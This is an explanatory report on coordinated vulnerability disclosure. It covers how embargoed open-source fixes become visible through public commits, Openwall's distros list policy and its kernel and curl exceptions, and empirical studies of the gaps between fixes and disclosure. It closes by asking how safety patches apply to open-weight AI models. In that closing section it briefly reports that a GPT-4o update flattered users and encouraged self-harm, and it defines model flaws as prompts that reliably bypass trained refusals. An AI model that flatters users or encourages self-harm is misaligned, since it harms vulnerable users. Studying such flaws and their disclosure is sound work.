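# Do Embargoed Security Fixes Leak Through Public Development, and Do Safety Patches for Open-Weight AI Models?

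## What is an embargoed fix, and what counts as a leak?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in software privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that everyone told early has agreed to keep it secret. An embargoed fix is the one they prepare in the meantime. Embargoes are especially hard for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and copy, because these projects do most of their work in public. A project that follows its usual process will publish the fix before it announces the flaw.

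The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) wrote for people who run such projects, treats the embargo as a trade-off. While the flaw is secret, attackers may find it themselves, and users don't know about it. Once the embargo ends, attackers who might never have found the flaw can learn of it quickly. The aim is therefore to have a fix ready to install when the embargo ends.

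### From private report to repaired computer

Suppose that on 1 March a researcher finds a flaw in a small open-source library (code that other programs build on) for reading image files. The example is invented, but its steps are ordinary. *Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the researcher the finder, and also the reporter once she tells someone. The people who maintain the library are the vendor, and a third party who helps with the arrangements is a coordinator. A deployer is anyone who has to install the fix, and their systems remain vulnerable until they do.

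An ordinary bug would go into the project's issue tracker, a usually public list of reported problems. The researcher instead writes privately to the maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project. They confirm the flaw and agree with her on a date to announce it.

A developer then writes the fix and saves it as a commit, a record of the change, its author, the date and a message explaining it. The diff is the part that shows which lines were removed and added. Other developers normally review the change before the maintainers accept it. On the hosting site GitHub, they do this in a pull request, a proposal to merge the change with a discussion attached. For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a developer instead emails the diff to a mailing list, where others reply. Accepted commits go into the project's repository and from there to its mirrors, which are copies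 of the repository on other servers. All of these records are development traces, and a maintainer who removes one may leave the others in place.

In the example, the commit reaches the public repository on 8 March. On 15 March the maintainers publish a release, a numbered version meant for installing. Many users wait to get it from their distribution, an organisation such as Debian that assembles programs into a complete operating system and ships its own updates. On 18 March the maintainers publish an advisory, a public notice of the flaw, what it affects and how to fix it. The advisory usually includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the same flaw across different notices.

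Even after an advisory is published, projects that depend on the faulty code may not be alerted. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) traced how advisories move through GitHub's database. GitHub alerts dependent projects only if its staff have reviewed the advisory. In September 2023 the database held 14,588 reviewed advisories and 197,609 unreviewed ones, and at least 63,852 of the unreviewed ones already had a CVE number. The paper also found 47 flaws with CVE numbers that were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, from which other advisory services take their entries.

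A project can keep nearly all of this private until the release. *How we coordinate embargoed releases* describes the process for Git, the open-source program that many projects use to store their commits. Reports go to a closed mailing list with a few dozen subscribers. Developers review fixes on that list or in a private copy of the repository, and packagers for Windows, macOS, Debian and other systems build their versions from the private copy. Less than a week before the release, the developers alert distributions through a closed pre-notification list. At about 10 a.m. Pacific time on release day, the maintainer pushes the code to the public repository and then sends the announcement, so the public first sees the fix on the day it can install it.

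The Linux kernel's developers work the other way round. Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* policy they may hold a fix back for a few days if somebody asks, but they prefer to release it as soon as it exists. What they keep confidential, unless the reporter agrees otherwise, is everything around the fix: the original report, any exploit, the CVE information, the reporter's name. The result is a quiet fix, a repair published without saying that it concerns security. (Research papers often call it a "silent fix".)

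Developers have reasons to work on security fixes in private and reasons to work on them in public. OpenSSF warns that an observant attacker may spot a flaw when developers test its patch in public. It also says that private work gets less feedback, so the fix may fail or break something else. It adds that GitHub's private workspaces for security fixes lacked the automatic testing that public ones have.

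### Three events that people call a leak

When people say that an embargoed flaw "leaked", they may mean that the fix was visible, that an outsider worked out what the fix was for, or that an insider disclosed the flaw.

A visible repair is a commit, review message or pull request that anyone could open, whether or not anyone has. Under the kernel's process, repairs are normally visible, and the embargo covers only what they mean. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the policy of the closed lists where Linux distributions learn of flaws, generally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. Openwall allows occasional exceptions, for instance when the fix does not look like a security fix. Such an exception makes sense only if someone can see a repair without understanding it.

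How easily a reader can recognise a security fix depends a good deal on what surrounds the diff. In May 2026 the blogger jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, gave one kernel fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. Given the commit's identifier, all three recognised it immediately. Given only the diff, one was sure it was a security patch, one thought it probably was, and one thought it probably was not. As jefftk stresses, this was one run per model with no control group, so it shows that context can matter but is weak evidence of how often outsiders succeed.

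An insider's breach of confidence is the only one of the three that Openwall calls a leak. A list member who shares or uses information beyond what the policy allows must urgently tell the reporter and the list, then investigate how far it went. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* gives everyday examples, such as an email copied to the wrong person or somebody talking too much at a conference. Merely knowing that a component has a flaw may be enough for a determined person to find it.

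A case from the same month shows how easily people confuse these. In late April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel, later nicknamed Dirty Frag, that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. According to jefftk, Kim followed the standard procedure of telling a closed list about the danger while the fix went through public channels. Disclosure was due on 12 May, but working attack code was already circulating on 7 May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reported the affair as a broken embargo.

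SiCk (2026), who wrote one of the circulating attacks, disagreed. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk's message to a public security list, describes the work as an n-day exploit, an attack built from a flaw whose fix is already public. Another researcher had publicly remarked that the commit resembled a recent, well-known kernel flaw. SiCk reported building the attack after reading the commit, without contacting anyone under embargo or knowing the planned date. In *Re*, a reply on the same list, Sam James (2026) of the Gentoo distribution wrote that he had seen a few people confused on this point and that correcting the record mattered. SiCk's message describes how a working attack was built from a public commit without an insider's help, but it is one person's account of their own work and covers only that piece of code, so it cannot rule out a breach elsewhere.

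If SiCk's account is right, nobody broke a promise, since SiCk had made none and Kim had kept his. The flaw was exposed by a process that publishes the fix before the advisory. Expelling members from the closed list, or telling fewer of them, would not have prevented this. Those measures are suited to breaches of confidence, because the chance that an embargo fails grows dramatically as more parties join, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. To avoid exposing a flaw through a public fix, a project can hold the commit back until release day, as Git does, or bring the release and the advisory forward. It can also try to make the commit look unremarkable so that readers don't infer the flaw, but this works only while nobody capable of inferring it is reading. In a 2022 debate on one of the public lists, a poster named Jason argued that attackers who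 read commit logs already have the vulnerability once a fix is public, so all that remains to delay is "an official announcement".

Two people can also find the same flaw separately. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did, according to jefftk. CERT/CC calls this rediscovery and advises a vendor who receives a second report to check that it is independent, then consider moving faster. The Linux kernel's developers treat flaws found with the help of AI as public from the start, because in their experience several researchers find them at once, often on the same day.

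CERT/CC regards an embargo as over in practice as soon as information about the flaw appears in public, however it got there, and wants everyone involved to be ready to publish whatever advice they have. It does not recommend punishing perceived "leakers". The Dirty Frag case suggests that someone who appears to have leaked information may not have done so.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the first public trace of a fix and the moment users are protected. For the invented image library it looks like this:

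| Date | Event | Days since the fix became public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Researcher reports the flaw privately | −7 |
| 8 March | Fix enters the public repository | 0 |
| 15 March | Maintainers publish the release | 7 |
| 18 March | Maintainers publish the advisory | 10 |
| 1 April | Half of users have updated | 24 |

The fix is public 7 days before anyone can install the release, 10 days before the advisory, and 24 days before half of users are safe. The other half are still exposed on 1 April, and the slowest to update may stay exposed for months.

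The 24 days fall into three parts. For the first 7, ordinary users can do nothing because there is no release. For the next 3, they could update but have no particular reason to hurry. For the last 14, the advisory is out, and the delay is due to users, their distributions or alerts that failed to reach them. A project directly controls only the first 10 days. If the maintainers had kept the commit private and published the commit, release and advisory together on 15 March, and users had again taken 14 days from the advisory, half of them would still have been safe by 29 March, but the window would have been 14 days long instead of 24.

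The window measures the opportunity for attack. If nobody understands the commit before 18 March, publishing it early has done no harm. An outsider who recognises the fix on 10 March has 5 days before the release and 22 days before the median user updates. If an insider talks on 4 March, the window has not opened, because there is no public fix yet and any attack would be a zero-day. Counting days from the first public trace therefore captures the risk from visible fixes but misses the risk from insiders talking.

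### The same question for a downloadable AI model

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Their developers usually don't release the training data or training code. In this report, a model flaw is a reproducible way in which a model's behaviour fails its safety aims, such as a wording that reliably gets it to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. This excludes bugs in the software that runs the model, which are ordinary software flaws fixed through ordinary commits. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reporting system for AI problems, uses "flaw" more broadly, to include any conditions or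 behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy. A safety patch is a change to a released model, or to the files shipped with it, meant to stop a known harmful behaviour.

Developers cannot take back open-weight models after releasing them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Tse and colleagues note that a corrected version helps only where someone chooses to adopt it, and that this includes people who build derivative models from the original weights by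 further training, merging or compression.

Old copies of software stay in use too, but a leaked software fix is dangerous only under four conditions. Outsiders must be able to see the change before users have it, and they must be able to work out the weakness from it. The weakness must still work on unpatched copies, and an attack must be able to harm the people running those copies in a way the coming update would have prevented. Do these conditions also hold for a model?

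## Who learns of a flaw before the public, and on what terms?

With ordinary software, what outsiders can see before users have a fix depends partly on whom the maintainers warn, because those people have their own publishing rules. There is good reason to warn distributions early. A distribution that first learns of a flaw from the advisory has to build, test and ship its update while attackers read the same advisory.

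Openwall runs two closed pre-notification lists. The linux-distros list reaches only Linux distributions, while the distros list also reaches other Unix-like systems, such as the BSD family. Reporters choose between them based on who needs to know. Anything sent through the closed lists must eventually be posted to a third list, oss-security, which is open to everyone.

### Getting onto the lists

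Openwall admits distributions as members but subscribes named people, each with their own encryption key, and refuses group addresses that would forward messages to others. A distribution qualifies if it is an actively maintained Unix-like system that makes substantial use of open-source components and has users outside its own organisation. It must also have a record, going back at least a year, of fixing security flaws within 10 days of their becoming public, and preferably much faster. Members get about a week of warning, sometimes two, and Openwall reasons that a distribution that takes "ages" to ship a fix would gain little from that. Distributions that merely rebuild another's packages need a special justification, since they would normally have to wait for the other distribution's update anyway.

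Applicants must also follow oss-security, be able to handle encrypted mail and offer to do some of the lists' work. An existing member, or someone who has been active on oss-security for years and has no tie to the applicant, must vouch for at least one of the people who would join. Once admitted, the new member can vouch for colleagues. Each application is discussed publicly on oss-security. Most of these conditions test whether a distribution would make good use of a warning, while the lists rely on the vouching and on members' word that they will keep it secret.

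### What reporters and members promise

Openwall asks reporters to consider telling the affected project first, so that a fix is ready when the distributions learn of the flaw. The reporter then sends one of the lists an email, preferably encrypted, and proposes a date for disclosing the flaw publicly. The list's server re-encrypts the message to each member's key. Subject lines are not encrypted, so reporters should keep sensitive details out of them.

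The embargo may last at most 14 days from that first message. Openwall prefers fewer than 7 days and considers one day the reasonable minimum, though in an extreme case even a few hours' notice may help.

Members may use what they learn only to prepare the fix for their own users and, in rare, extreme cases, to protect the servers most critical to those users' security, with changes that reveal as little as possible. They may tell colleagues who need to know for either purpose and accept the same terms. They may not tell the rest of their company or its customers, or release the fix early as an unexplained update. A member that leaks must admit it to the reporter and the list and explain how it will prevent another leak.

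When the embargo ends, the reporter must post to oss-security with enough detail for someone outside the closed lists to fix the flaw. A reporter who shared a working exploit may wait up to 30 days to publish it, roughly the time others might need to write their own.

This duty to publish may matter as much as the secrecy. Jason Donenfeld, a member of the Linux kernel's security team, considered it the lists' main value because a company cannot keep an embarrassing flaw undisclosed once it has been reported to distros. Thadeu Lima de Souza Cascardo pointed out in the same discussion that the kernel's own security list had no such mechanism.

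### The kernel exception

As a general rule, Openwall treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, whether or not an embargo has begun. A reporter whose fix is already public should write to oss-security and skip the closed lists. If the fix becomes public during an embargo, the posting to oss-security is due immediately. The maintainers of the invented image library put their fix in the public repository on 8 March, so they could not then have asked distributions to keep quiet until the advisory on 18 March.

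Solar Designer (2022), the pseudonymous person who runs the lists, writes in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* that the rule worked well for most projects. The major exception was the Linux kernel, with its quiet fixes. Its maintainers had reluctantly gone along with the lists' rule for some years.

In February 2022, a reporter who had already shared a kernel flaw with linux-distros planned to ignore the list's policy. A member from a major distribution tried to enforce it. It then emerged that a kernel maintainer had known of the conflict but sent the reporter to the list anyway, expecting members to be "reasonable" and not insist. After that, people on the list felt discouraged from enforcing the policy. Solar Designer took the matter to oss-security in May. He said he liked none of the five options he presented, which ranged from doing nothing to closing the list.

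Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the kernel's security team, wanted the rule relaxed. A patch posted in public gets more reviewers and a much wider range of automated tests than the team has in private. Yet linux-distros treated such a posting as a broken embargo and announced the flaw immediately, which in his view helped no one. He proposed that an embargo should stay in place after a patch is posted publicly, unless the patch or the discussion around it revealed the security problem. The fix could then reach users' machines before anyone announced what it was for. He also asked why this should apply only to the kernel, since smaller projects have the same need.

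Donenfeld, whose remark about "an official announcement" comes from this debate, wanted no exception. For a time he had searched commit logs nearly every day for disguised security fixes, and he wrote that people were certainly finding, trading and exploiting them. Anyone who can write a kernel exploit can also read a commit log. He suggested that linux-distros forward to oss-security every report of a flaw whose fix was public, without deciding case by case.

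Kroah-Hartman replied that attackers come in different "grades", ranging from people who run Metasploit, a ready-made attack toolkit, to people who can study a kernel change and work out how to attack a system that lacks it. Keeping quiet about a fix for a short time helps against the first group, because some users will have installed it before the toolkit includes the attack. The only remedy he saw against people who read every commit was to develop the kernel in private, which he rejected.

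The two agreed about what a skilled reader of commits can do but disagreed about how much of the danger comes from such readers, and neither offered figures. SiCk's Dirty Frag attack is the kind Donenfeld had in mind, though it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Solar Designer expected that the exception would force member distributions to hold back their updated kernels until the embargo ended, leaving most Linux users vulnerable to anyone who had understood the commit. Vegard Nossum of Oracle, which distributes Linux, said that distributions would prefer to release their finished updates at the same time as the kernel project released the source code. Failing that, he backed Kroah-Hartman's proposal. Solar Designer counted about 4.5 votes for relaxing the rule and one, Donenfeld's, for keeping it, but did not treat the count as binding.

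On 24 May 2022 Solar Designer added an exception for kernel flaws that the kernel's security team is handling or has very recently handled. When Kroah-Hartman had earlier asked about other projects, he replied that this conflict kept arising only with the kernel. Flaws in Firefox and Chrome, for instance, generally never reached the distros list, and he could not recall either side being unhappy about it.

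### The curl exception

A second project, curl, soon asked for the same treatment, with a more specific complaint about secrecy. Daniel Stenberg (2023), who leads the widely used data-transfer program, writes in *Pre-notification dilemmas* that he had warned the distros list of almost 130 pending curl flaws since 2011. Under its old policy, the project made a security fix public no earlier than 48 hours before the release, which was long enough for the automated tests but gave other people very little time to try the fix. Curl had shipped defective security fixes several times, and some did not even correct the reported problem. Stenberg believed the short window was one reason.

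The project therefore began publishing fixes for flaws of low or medium severity much earlier, describing them as ordinary bug fixes. Stenberg accepted that an attacker might notice one of these fixes and gain extra time, so he kept the old arrangement for more serious flaws.

In March 2023, the week before curl 8.0.0 came out, Stenberg wrote to the distros list about six flaws. Members replied that the public commits ruled out an embargo, but that they could make an exception this once. Stenberg objected that only the fixes were public. He argued that it would take serious effort and good insight to notice that a particular commit concerned security, and more to turn that suspicion into an attack. He announced that he would stop warning the list until its policy changed. Because curl flaws rarely rate above medium, distributions would have lost nearly all their early notice.

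Solar Designer (2023), in *semi-public issues on (linux-)distros*, acknowledged that Openwall had little to decide, because the curl project had already chosen to publish some fixes early and refusing an embargo would only keep the distributions from hearing about them. He proposed a standing exception, citing curl's exemplary handling of earlier flaws. Johannes Segitz, the only person who replied, agreed and suggested extending the idea to any project with a proven record, perhaps after a vote. On 14 May 2023 Solar Designer adopted the exception for curl alone, reasoning that a vote would require discussing each project's needs anyway, so they might as well do that when a project asked.

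The two exceptions differ in the severity of the flaws they cover. Openwall grants the kernel exception according to who is handling the flaw, with no limit on severity, so it can cover a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a machine. The curl exception excludes serious flaws. When curl had a high-severity flaw that October, its first in almost two and a half years, Stenberg notified the distros list roughly a week before the release on the 11th. He also warned the public that an important fix was coming, but kept the details private.

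### A security team that announces nothing

The Linux kernel's security team does a different job from Openwall's lists. Its members help check a report, bring in the maintainers of the affected code and get a fix merged. Before the kernel's developers revised their rules in 2026, the kernel's policy described the team's private address as "not a disclosure channel". The team assigned no CVE numbers and signed no confidentiality agreements. In *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, Kroah-Hartman (2023) gives his own summary of the team's practice, which is to fix the flaw as soon as possible, accept no embargo longer than seven days and make no announcements. Team members serve as individuals and may not tell even their employers about a flaw before it is resolved, according to LWN.net's brief *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work*. A distribution that employs a team member therefore gets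 no head start.

When distributions heard of a kernel flaw early, it was normally because the reporter had also written to linux-distros, which has its own time limit. The kernel team allowed a delay of up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14, counted from when a robust fix was ready. Openwall counts from the first message to its list, whether or not a fix exists. If a researcher wrote to both on 1 March and the fix was ready on 20 March, Openwall's limit would expire on 15 March, five days before the fix, while the kernel team's seven days would run from 20 to 27 March.

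The kernel's developers grew warier of this combination. An earlier version of their policy said that fixes for sensitive flaws might need to be coordinated with linux-distros and offered the team's help. In a later version of the Linux kernel documentation, they told reporters never to contact linux-distros before discussing it with the team. After that, they asked reporters to wait until the maintainers of the affected code had accepted a fix. Openwall now also tells reporters of kernel flaws to contact the kernel's team first, wait for the fix, and only then write to linux-distros.

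### Longer embargoes and private workspaces

OpenStack, a collection of open-source programs for running cloud services, allows more time. Since its *Vulnerability Management Policy Changes* of February 2020, a report may stay private for up to 90 days except in unusual circumstances. This is compatible with Openwall's 14-day limit because OpenStack notifies the distributions only at the end of that period.

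Under OpenStack's *Vulnerability Management Process*, a small team receives the report and adds reviewers from the affected program. They attach the patch to the private report, keep it out of the public review system and approve it there in advance. The team warns linux-distros and a list of organisations that build on OpenStack only once the patch is ready. The document gives the length of this advance notice as 5 to 10 business days in one place and 3 to 5 in another. At 15:00 UTC on the chosen day, the team opens the report to the public, puts the patches through an accelerated public review and publishes the advisory shortly afterwards.

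OpenStack's team doesn't treat the 90 days as a target. If a fix is likely to take more than about two weeks or needs a complex patch, the team thinks it's usually better to work in the open. It also ends an embargo when significant details become public. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, wrote that new reports had surged and that trying to manage them all in private was causing more accidental embargo breaches, some before distributions had received enough warning. He planned to keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

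A project without such a team can use GitHub's private tools. Maintainers can open a draft advisory, discuss the flaw there and publish the advisory when they are ready. To write the fix, they create a temporary private fork, a closed copy of the repository that only people with access to the draft can see. These forks lack automated testing, which OpenSSF counts as a drawback. GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability* explains that outside tools are deliberately denied access to keep information about the flaw secure. The maintainers merge all the pending changes at once, and GitHub doesn't enforce any rules the project has set to protect its main code from unchecked changes.

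These forks let a project work in secret without requiring it to warn anyone. The maintainers choose whom to invite and when to publish. If they want distributions to have updates ready on the day of publication, they still have to tell the distributions separately.

### How long the secrets last

Openwall publishes figures on how long flaws stay on its closed lists before they reach oss-security. Its 2026 statistics cover 139 reports made between January and October. The mean embargo was 8.62 days and the median was 6.73. The shortest lasted 0.07 days (less than two hours) and the longest 57.65 days. Counting the individual entries gives 79 embargoes shorter than the preferred 7 days. Another 40 lasted between 7 and 14 days, 11 exceeded the 14-day limit by less than a day, and 9 lasted more than 17 days.

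Those nine account for most of the difference between the mean and the median. Without them the mean would be about 6.8 days. Several were secret for less time than the table shows. The table lists an embargo of 31.98 days for a flaw in GNU sed, a text-editing tool, because nobody posted it to oss-security until 13 May. It had been public elsewhere since 22 April, 11.01 days after the list received the report. A flaw in Kata Containers, which isolates programs from one another, was published elsewhere after 6.26 days but not posted to oss-security until 26.49 days. The two postings to oss-security came 17 minutes apart, which suggests that somebody was clearing a backlog.

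The longest case, at 57.65 days, concerned a supposed flaw in the software that starts a Linux computer. The eventual posting to oss-security called it "AI slop". In another case, at 42.07 days, the author had withdrawn the report, which was about the BusyBox toolkit. But late posting doesn't account for every long figure. One kernel flaw took 20.17 days, and its disclosure had been planned for 19 days after the first message.

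Very short figures also need to be read with care. Dirty Frag is listed at 0.17 days, about four hours, although its reporter had asked for five days. The shortest entry is for an rsync release that fixed regressions, so it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can prepare a new security fix.

Openwall's statistics list 44 reports for January to July 2025. The middle column below covers the same months of 2026, calculated from Openwall's entries.

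| | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 44 | 91 | 139 |
| Mean embargo, days | 7.17 | 9.92 | 8.62 |
| Median embargo, days | 7.01 | 6.90 | 6.73 |
| Shortest, days | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Longest, days | 20.16 | 57.65 | 57.65 |

The number of reports roughly doubled, while the typical embargo length hardly changed. The mean rose because of the same nine cases, all of which reached the lists between March and July. The number of reports is only a rough guide to the number of flaws. In April 2026 curl sent six messages about six flaws, and in October it sent one message about 24.

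These durations also leave out the time before the distributions heard about a flaw. For some entries, Openwall records a second duration, from the message to the closed list until the first public posting elsewhere. It is positive if the public posting came later, as with GNU sed, and negative if something was already public, as with several curl flaws in 2025. The fix for one of these, CVE-2025-0665, was public on 12 December 2024. Stenberg warned the distros list 47.03 days later, and the advisory followed 7.70 days after that. The main embargo column shows only the 7.70 days, but anyone could have read the fix for nearly 55 days before the advisory. In 2026, only the sed and Kata Containers entries have a second duration. Openwall links to public commits or pull requests for many of that year's curl flaws but doesn't record when they appeared, so it is unclear from the figures whether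 such long gaps have become rarer.

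## Which public traces have revealed pending fixes, and how early?

Several groups of researchers have used projects' own records to measure gaps like curl's, between the first public trace of a flaw or its fix and the announcement. They worked from published advisories, so they already knew which commits had fixed security flaws and could check what had been visible earlier. The gaps they found range from a day or two to several years, partly because projects differ and partly because the researchers did not all measure between the same two events.

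### Links to closed bug reports

The oldest of these measurements, *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011), covers about a year of Firefox development, between the releases of Firefox 3 and Firefox 3.5. Mozilla, which develops the browser, kept reports of security flaws in the same tracker as ordinary bugs but closed them to the public. Its developers put the fixes into the public repository before the release, and commit descriptions regularly included the bug number. If that number led to a page that outsiders could not open, the commit probably concerned security.

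Barth and colleagues reconstructed what Firefox's tracker would have shown on each day. For Firefox 3, an outsider could have identified, on 260 of 300 days, at least one security fix that users did not yet have. For Firefox 3.5, the figure was 219 of 232 days. The usual assumption had been that security fixes would go unnoticed among other patches. Firefox 3 received 125 security fixes and 14,416 other patches, so about one patch in 116 fixed a vulnerability.

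These figures count days, and one fix can account for many of them. Mozilla shipped security updates about once a month. If an outsider identified a fix 20 days before the next update, Barth and colleagues counted 20 days of extra exposure, and a second fix identified later in the same period added nothing. When they required three identifiable fixes in each period before starting to count, the total fell only from 260 days to 238, so the exposure did not depend on one careless commit a month.

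They compared it with the time users took to install an available update, estimated at 3.4 days on average, and found that the bug links lengthened the total window by a factor of 9.4. The 3.4 days cover only the fastest 80% of users. Including the slowest fifth would lengthen the baseline and reduce the factor.

Mozilla responded to the problem by obscuring its commit descriptions. To test how much this could help, Barth and colleagues had a standard statistical program rank new patches without the descriptions, using information such as the author, the size of the change and the part of the code it touched. Because the program was trained on earlier fixes, they excluded its first 50 days and measured its performance over the remaining 229. They calculated how many days of exposure would result if someone read one or two patches a day, either from the top of the ranking or at random.

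| Patches read each day | Firefox 3: days added in about 8 months | Firefox 3.5: days added in about 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from the ranking | 89 | 97 |
| 1, at random | 47 | 25 |
| 2, from the ranking | 148 | 113 |
| 2, at random | 82 | 44 |

Examining two ranked patches a day would have added nearly five months of exposure for Firefox 3 over a period of about eight months. Picking two patches a day at random would have added more than half as much, simply because the fixes were public. The ranking made a much bigger difference for Firefox 3.5.

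Removing any single clue would have helped little. The most informative clue was the author's name. Only 38 of the 516 contributors to Firefox 3 wrote any security fixes, and the four with the highest share of security fixes all belonged to Mozilla's security group. But when Barth and colleagues withheld the names from the program, the added exposure fell by only 8 days on average. Mozilla also could not have hidden the names without breaking its agreement with contributors.

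These results assume a reader who recognises a security fix on sight and can turn it into an attack the same day. Barth and colleagues did not test whether anyone could write the attack, but they did examine what happens when the reader misses fixes. To reach roughly the same 148 days, a reader who overlooked one security fix would have had to read 12 patches a day instead of 2, and a reader who overlooked two would have had to read 18.

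### Fixes that nobody had discussed

Linux kernel developers require patches to appear on a public mailing list before they enter the main repository, but make an exception for security fixes. Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues reasoned in *The Sound of Silence* (2020) that a fix prepared in private would therefore appear in the repository with no public history.

Ramsauer and colleagues subscribed to all of the Linux kernel's public mailing lists, about 200, and collected 516,197 messages between May and December 2019. They compared the patches in those messages with 30,396 commits written over the same seven months. About 96% of the commits matched something on a list, leaving 1,240 unmatched. They set aside 64 commits that undid earlier changes and 48 by Linus Torvalds, who runs the project, and reviewed the other 1,128 by hand. They found 29 commits that fixed 12 vulnerabilities. They wrote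 to 12 patch authors, who all confirmed that the patches were security fixes.

A fix developed in secret stands out in a project where almost every other change has a public history. Firefox had a similar problem, since closing a bug report to the public protected the details but drew attention to the commit that referred to it. In both projects, the secrecy was noticeable only because the developers otherwise worked so openly.

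Ramsauer and colleagues note that public discussion of a fix before it enters the repository would defeat their method. Kroah-Hartman had wanted linux-distros to tolerate such discussion. Discussing the fix in public can keep a project from looking unusual, but it also gives every reader of the list more time with the fix.

A missing discussion was also a fairly weak sign on its own. Only one in 39 of the commits that Ramsauer and colleagues checked by hand was a confirmed security fix. Many of the others were ordinary patches that a maintainer had never posted. Fourteen maintainers who had written such patches confirmed this to the researchers, typically saying they had forgotten. One had done it 40 times in seven months and was surprised that the number was so high. These lapses made the security fixes somewhat harder to pick out, but only about six of the kernel's roughly 215 daily commits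 lacked a public history, so an observer had few to check.

Ramsauer and colleagues report in their abstract an advantage of 2 to 179 days "before public disclosure". But the days they list run from when a fix was published until Ubuntu 18.04 or Debian 10 added it to its own version of the kernel, so they measure how long two distributions took to pick up a public fix. Users then still had to install the update. Ubuntu's median for the 12 vulnerabilities works out at about 50 days. Debian dates are listed for only nine, with a median of 18 days. The 179 days were Ubuntu's delay in fixing a flaw in AppArmor, a component that limits what programs may do. Debian added that fix after 60 days.

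Ubuntu had applied three of the fixes before they became public, one of them a day early and the other two five days early. Two of the three were for flaws resembling Spectre, a weakness in how processors run code ahead of time, and the kernel's developers had secretly shared those fixes with distributions. Someone who spotted the three fixes in the public repository would have had a head start only over users who were slow to update, not over Ubuntu itself.

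Nobody knows how many kernel fixes went through private channels during those months, so the share that the 12 represent is also unknown. The method also misses any security fix that developers discussed in public, however quietly.

### Commit dates and disclosure dates

Both of these studies looked closely at a single project. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, a 2017 conference paper by Li and Paxson, used a much larger sample to compare the dates of security fixes with the dates on which the flaws became publicly known. Li and Paxson took the entries in the US National Vulnerability Database that linked to a fix in a Git repository, which gave them 4,080 commits in 682 repositories, covering 3,094 CVE numbers. They checked 100 of the commits by hand, and all were security fixes.

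Deciding when a flaw had become public was harder, because the database may list a flaw long after it is widely known, sometimes years later. One flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, was discussed on a public mailing list in July 2013 but had no entry until October 2016. Li and Paxson therefore collected dates from the advisories, mailing lists and bug reports that each entry cited, and used the earliest as their estimate. The median estimate was 27 days earlier than the database's date.

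Nearly 70% of the flaws had a fix dated before disclosure, and for over half the gap exceeded a week. A shorter article published the following year under the same title (Li and Paxson, 2018) puts that gap at more than two weeks without explaining the change, and one week is the safer figure. The article adds that over a third of the flaws with fixes went undisclosed for more than a month.

Developers had fixed 88.1% of the most severe flaws by the time of disclosure, against 58.8% of the least severe. Among flaws fixed before disclosure, Li and Paxson found no significant difference by severity in how far ahead the fix came. They attribute this to projects saving up fixes of every kind for the next scheduled release. On these figures, projects were not holding back their most dangerous fixes until just before disclosure.

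Ramsauer and colleagues raise a serious objection to this kind of measurement: a commit may become public later than its recorded date. Git records when a developer made the commit on their own machine. Suppose the maintainers of the invented image library committed their fix on 8 March, kept it in a private copy of the repository, and published it with the disclosure on 15 March. The public repository would still show 8 March, and Li and Paxson's method would report that the fix came seven days before the disclosure, even though both became public at the same time. The Git project itself prepares its security releases this way.

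Li and Paxson's 70% is therefore best read as the share of flaws that developers had repaired before disclosure. An unknown part of those repairs was publicly readable at the time. The measured gaps between repair and disclosure may be too long for another reason, since the study could take disclosure dates from only 16 websites and will have missed some earlier announcements. The typical project showed much the same pattern as the whole collection, so the results don't depend heavily on the kernel, which accounts for more than 900 of the CVE numbers.

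More recently, Marta Rybczynska of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, reported similar gaps in the abstract of a conference talk (Rybczynska, 2025). The abstract describes traces of fixes found in several high-impact projects days or even weeks before the advisory, but it names no projects and gives no counts.

*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest gaps. The researchers collected 20,951 flaws that had a GitHub issue, commit or pull request older than their entry in the National Vulnerability Database. For 3,228 of them (15.4%), the gap was at least a year. The researchers then examined a sample of 94, spending about three hours on each, and found that the median time to produce a fix was 9 days and the median time to disclosure was 619 days.

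Much of that gap may reflect late record-keeping rather than a leak. In 65 of the 94 cases, the developers had fixed the flaw and the database entry came much later, with no public explanation. One fix from September 2015 had no entry until July 2019. Sridharkumar and colleagues used the database's date as the date of disclosure, so a flaw that a project had announced on its own website years before would still count as undisclosed. The FreeRDP flaw shows that this can happen.

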